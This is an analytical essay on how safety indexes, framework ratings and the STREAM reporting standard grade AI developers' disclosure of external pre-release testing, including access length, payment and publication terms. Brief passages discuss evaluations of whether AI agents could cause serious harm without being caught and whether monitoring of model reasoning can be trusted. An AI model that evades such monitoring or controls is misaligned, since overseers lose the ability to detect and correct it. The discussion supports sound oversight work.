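The pledges also do not specify what embedded evaluators will examine. METR's published proposal covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up its research. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with agent monitoring, security controls and alignment. The two lists overlap, but only METR's includes the pace of research as a separate item. A company could host evaluators for months without any outside check on a subject that readers assumed was included.

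Anthropic's current terms put its models' architecture off limits to METR, which has used such information before. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR based its confidence in monitoring partly on information about the models' architecture, which showed that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If METR makes the same argument about a future Claude model, it may have to take Anthropic's word for that step, and METR should say so in its access statement.

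## How outside indexes grade this disclosure

Few readers will compare a system card line by line with an evaluator's own access statement, but several organisations do part of that work and publish scores. Of the current indexes, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers access terms in the most detail.

### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator in the Risk Assessment domain, Pre-deployment External Safety Testing, covers whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and how independent those outsiders are in their affiliation, methods, access and freedom to publish. The evidence includes the evaluators' names and qualifications, the depth and length of their access, and their pay.

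Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each of nine companies a 35-question survey, including six questions on external testing. Five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. The survey is a company's main chance to put its case, because the published method includes no step for companies to respond to draft grades. The institute does give an address for corrections.

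Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for the whole Risk Assessment domain and decides how much each of the domain's six indicators should count, so the external testing indicator has no fixed weight or grade of its own. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. If reviewers counted the Risk Assessment indicators equally, external testing would make up 1/36 of the overall score, a little under 3%.

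The table shows what the reviewers had in front of them on external testing, along with the grade for the whole domain.

| Company and model | Evaluators | Deepest access | Longest access | Payment | Publication | Finished before broad internal use? | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release checkpoints, with chain of thought for the alignment test | Not given | Not given | Evaluator may publish after company review | Not given | C+ |
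| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American government institutes, and others | Helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks | Offered to all; some decline | Pre-release results need approval | No | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | 2–3 weeks | Yes | Google publishes a summary and has the final say on it | Not given | C+ |
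| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Not given | Not given | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | – | – | – | – | F |

The reviewers also gave an F to Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, for which the staff found no public mention of external testing.

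A neighbouring indicator, Independent Review of Safety Evaluations, covers whether outsiders checked the company's own tests and its interpretation of them. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned". Illinois' audit law may begin to change these entries in 2028 because it requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report, but the audits don't have to judge the quality of a company's tests.

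### Tracing Anthropic's C+

Nobody publishes a grade for the external-testing indicator, so the most specific score a reader can trace is the domain grade. Anthropic's, for example, is a C+. The evidence sheet cites six pages of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card and Anthropic's survey answers. From these, the reviewers could learn that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model for cyberattacks and misalignment, and that the institute could read the model's full chain of thought in the misalignment test.

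They could not learn how long the institute had the model, whether it finished testing before Anthropic's staff were widely using the model, whether the two organisations had financial or other ties, or whether Anthropic stored the test data. In the survey, Anthropic named the institute and described the publication terms, but did not answer the questions about length of access and data storage.

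Three invented sentences in the system card would fill all of these gaps, if they were true:

> The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 from [date] to [date] ([number] business days), before we made the model widely available to our staff. We paid the institute no fee, and neither organisation depends on the other for income or has a role in the other's governance. We did not store the institute's prompts or the model's answers.

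Anthropic had disclosed the last point before. In the evidence for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute cited a statement on Anthropic's website that external evaluators used settings that prevented data storage. The newer sheet lists the point as "Not specified". Anthropic may have changed its practice, or the institute's staff may not have carried the statement over. Developers can avoid this problem by repeating their standing terms in every system card.

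The sentences would change the evidence sheet, but they might not change the grade. Judging by the published scores, a C+ covers anything from 2.3 up to 2.7. If the reviewers weighted the six indicators equally and raised Anthropic by a full letter on external testing, its domain score would rise by 1/6, or about 0.17. That would produce a B- only if the score had already been at least 2.53. Its overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.69, still a C+.

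The same improvement would have helped OpenAI more, because an extra 0.03 would have restored its C+. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 in the 2026 edition, which lowered its grade to a C. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives a C+, but the scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give a C.) Since a letter grade can change on a difference this small, it is worth checking the scores before treating the change as news.

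Extra sentences would also not address the main complaint, which one reviewer described as Anthropic's "minimal external footprint". The sheet for Opus 4.7 lists only one evaluator, while the sheet for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed two. To answer the criticism, Anthropic would have to invite more evaluators or, if others took part, name them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch

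The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about their models in general, so outside testing is a small part of it. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies, with an average score of 41 and a high of 95 for IBM (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists xAI and Midjourney as the lowest scorers, at 14 each, with the large AI developers in the middle. It also finds that third-party involvement is limited.

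This index gives companies a larger role than a survey does. For the 2024 edition, its makers asked 19 developers to write their own reports on 100 indicators, and 14 did. The makers then scored whether each disclosure satisfied the indicator. The scoring is easy to follow, but each indicator is worth only about one point in a hundred. Yes-or-no scoring also works better for whether a company publishes its system prompt than for whether it "describes external evaluation", which could be true of both a three-day test and a three-month one. An indicator would have to require the number of days to distinguish them.

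Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch rates what developers do to prevent catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it on 15 September 2025, two weeks after his last update to AISafetyClaims.org, a companion site on companies' safety claims. Both sites therefore predate the models in the table above that companies released from that autumn on, as well as the first transparency reports under California's SB 53. Their ratings are still useful for comparison, but not as a verdict on current practice.

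The AI Safety Index partly covers compliance with the Seoul commitments and state laws. Its indicator on the Seoul commitments assesses whether companies developed safety frameworks, not whether they explained the role of outsiders. The evidence sheet on external testing quotes California's duty to summarise evaluators' involvement and attributes the same duty to New York and Illinois law, but reviewers received this as background, not as a grading standard. A poor grade is therefore not a finding that a company broke the law, and a company that had broken it could not rely much on a good grade as a defence.

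### Ratings of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a risk management non-profit. The team used 65 weighted criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

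Two of the criteria directly concern outside testing, one on whether third parties replicate the company's evaluations and the other on whether the company shares the results. Both apply to the text of the framework, so a company can score well on replication before any outsider has repeated a test, or score nothing if it gives evaluators excellent access but its framework doesn't mention them.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The AI Safety Index has an example of the first problem. Its reviewers credited Anthropic's framework with provisions for outside reviews of its risk reports, but the Risk Assessment sheet for Claude Opus 4.7 records no independent review. Both entries can be correct, since the framework is a promise, but the sheet is better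 evidence of what happened with that model.

Framework ratings still help readers judge a disclosure because they show what to compare it with. If a company promised replication by third parties, its system card should name the third party or explain why there was none. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used vague phrases such as "as appropriate" for significant actions, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had kept its word.

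The ratings are also easy to challenge. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to a sentence the raters missed. The AI Safety Index keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a company can correct the evidence but cannot see how much any item counted toward its grade.

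### STREAM

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers can use it as a template for their reports, and others can use it to grade those reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

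The checklist has six groups of questions:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, what result would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example of a task
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of tasks, and how people or a model marked the answers
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods the testers used to bring out the model's ability
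- **Model performance:** typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how people performed on the same tasks, or another comparison
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements

A grader applies the first five groups to each test, but can apply the last one once to the whole report. The grade measures only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard does not address the quality of the tests or of the conclusions about risk, so a full account of a weak test can score well.

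STREAM is strong on the technical access terms, but its checklist has little on the relationship between the developer and an outside evaluator.

| Access term | What the STREAM checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version or versions |
| Safeguards | Those active during the test |
| Elicitation | Techniques, and any changes made because of safeguards |
| Time | Only the time allowed for interpreting results before release |
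| Depth of access | No separate item |
| Information from the developer | No item |
| Payment and other ties | No item |
| Publication terms | No item, though notable disagreements over the results should appear |

Under STREAM, the invented null result from Harrow Biosecurity would earn marks for reporting the number of tasks, the checkpoint, the safeguards, the token budget and who judged the answers. It would lose marks because it didn't report how often its two biologists agreed, include an example task or compare the model with human performance. It would earn no marks for disclosing the 20 business days, the $240,000 fee or the developer's right to comment.

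STREAM's omissions are understandable because the standard also applies to developers' own tests, where no outside evaluator needs access. But two of the organisations whose staff helped write it, METR and SecureBio, regularly test other companies' models, so they know how much these terms matter. McCaslin and colleagues mention Staufer and colleagues' proposal for "audit cards", which would cover the context of an evaluation, including access to datasets and computing power. A grader could use STREAM for the test itself and add a few questions about time, information, payment and publication.

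STREAM also has a sensible way to handle details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer can give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The same method would work for the few access terms that are sensitive, such as how the developer disabled a filter. It would not work well if the third party had also tested the model under a contract that let the developer edit that party's statements.

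### Whether the indexes agree

Anthropic comes first in the AI Safety Index and the framework ratings, and xAI does badly in the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The indexes appear to agree, but they are not fully independent, so the experts behind them may share blind spots. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and underlying evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the scoring. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Foundation Model Transparency Index and STREAM.

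Even where the indexes rank developers in the same order, their scores differ. Anthropic's framework got a B- from the reviewers of the AI Safety Index but 34% from SaferAI, though they graded different editions of the framework on very different scales. IBM, which leads on transparency by a wide margin, is not in the AI Safety Index. A developer that advertises first place in one index should therefore say what that index measured.

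A reader can't tell from any of these scores whether a particular evaluator had adequate access. The AI Safety Index comes closest, but its grading scale for Risk Assessment combines external review with the quality of internal tests and the control of serious harms. For external input, the scale gives an A for "independent review", a B for "limited external review" and a D for "no external review". It doesn't mention the length or depth of access.

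### Whether naming an evaluator counts for more than good access

In its survey answers for the previous edition, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an external evaluator had access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, and that the deepest access was to a helpful-only or base model. On paper, this was longer than OpenAI's two to three weeks for GPT-5. But xAI did not name its evaluators, while OpenAI named nine. The reviewers gave xAI a D for Risk Assessment and OpenAI a B.

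OpenAI may not have received the higher grade for naming its evaluators, because it also reported far more on its internal tests. But nobody could ask xAI's unnamed evaluators whether they really had five weeks, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Naming evaluators should therefore carry some weight in the grade.

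Still, counting the evaluators named can overstate how much testing took place. The 2026 sheet for GPT-5.5 lists METR, with a note that METR did not test that model directly. OpenAI said in the survey that METR had early access but chose not to evaluate the model, because it had limited capacity and was working on a longer assessment.

The survey questions make it easy to give flattering answers without lying, because they ask for the deepest access and the longest period that *any* evaluator had, which may come from different tests. The time categories are also too coarse to check against the EU code's example of 20 business days, because "more than 3 weeks" includes both shorter and longer periods.

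In 2026, the Future of Life Institute fixed a similar problem with independence by starting to ask about each evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company. If it asked about access and dates in the same way, with one row per evaluator, companies would have no incentive to give one favoured evaluator generous terms for the sake of the survey. There is no direct evidence that any company has done this.

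Companies can also be criticised for what they disclose. OpenAI disclosed that the external tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use had begun. The report criticised the timing and recommended that OpenAI evaluate internal risks earlier. Anthropic and Google, whose sheets have "Not specified" for the same item, received no such recommendation. The report also describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, although its evidence sheet records an answer from Meta.

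The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and its indicators focus on areas where meaningful differences are visible. That is a fair defence of an index that covers 37 subjects. For access terms, though, the index could tell reviewers to score an unanswered question below a mediocre answer, which would give companies less reason to leave a short test undisclosed.

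### Whether scores change what companies do

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They add that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to call it impractical. This second argument applies well to access terms, because Google and OpenAI have both reported how long their evaluators had access to a model. Anthropic and Meta would struggle to argue that this information is too sensitive to publish.

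The surveys have produced some new information, and much of the table above comes from companies' answers to them. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and called this a win for transparency. But participation is voluntary, and in 2026 xAI did not submit a response for the first time since the first edition. Its overall rank fell from fourth to seventh, a risk that evidently did not persuade it to respond.

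Meta, by contrast, went from no recorded external testing for Llama 4 in the previous edition to eight listed organisations for Muse Spark in the new one. Google went from not naming its testers to naming them. The index may have contributed to both changes, but so may California's reporting duty, which took effect between the two editions. The public dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have influenced Google.

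Changes in testers' access are less encouraging than changes in naming them. The longest period of access that Google reported fell from between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's stayed at two to three weeks. The models differ, and a smaller update may need less testing, so this does not prove a decline. But Google's Risk Assessment grade was a C+ both times, so neither naming its testers nor giving them less time visibly affected the grade.

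The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the fall as a real deterioration. Part of it may be due to changes in the index, since Stanford CRFM added four companies it had not scored before and made several indicators stricter so that only useful disclosures would count. Stricter indicators are a reasonable response to companies that write just enough to earn a point, but they make scores harder to compare across years.

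*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers a plausible reason why the largest developers stay in the middle of the index, which is that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If that is right, an index can lead a developer to name its evaluators once its competitors do, but will seldom lead it to be the first to disclose an approval right or a four-day test.
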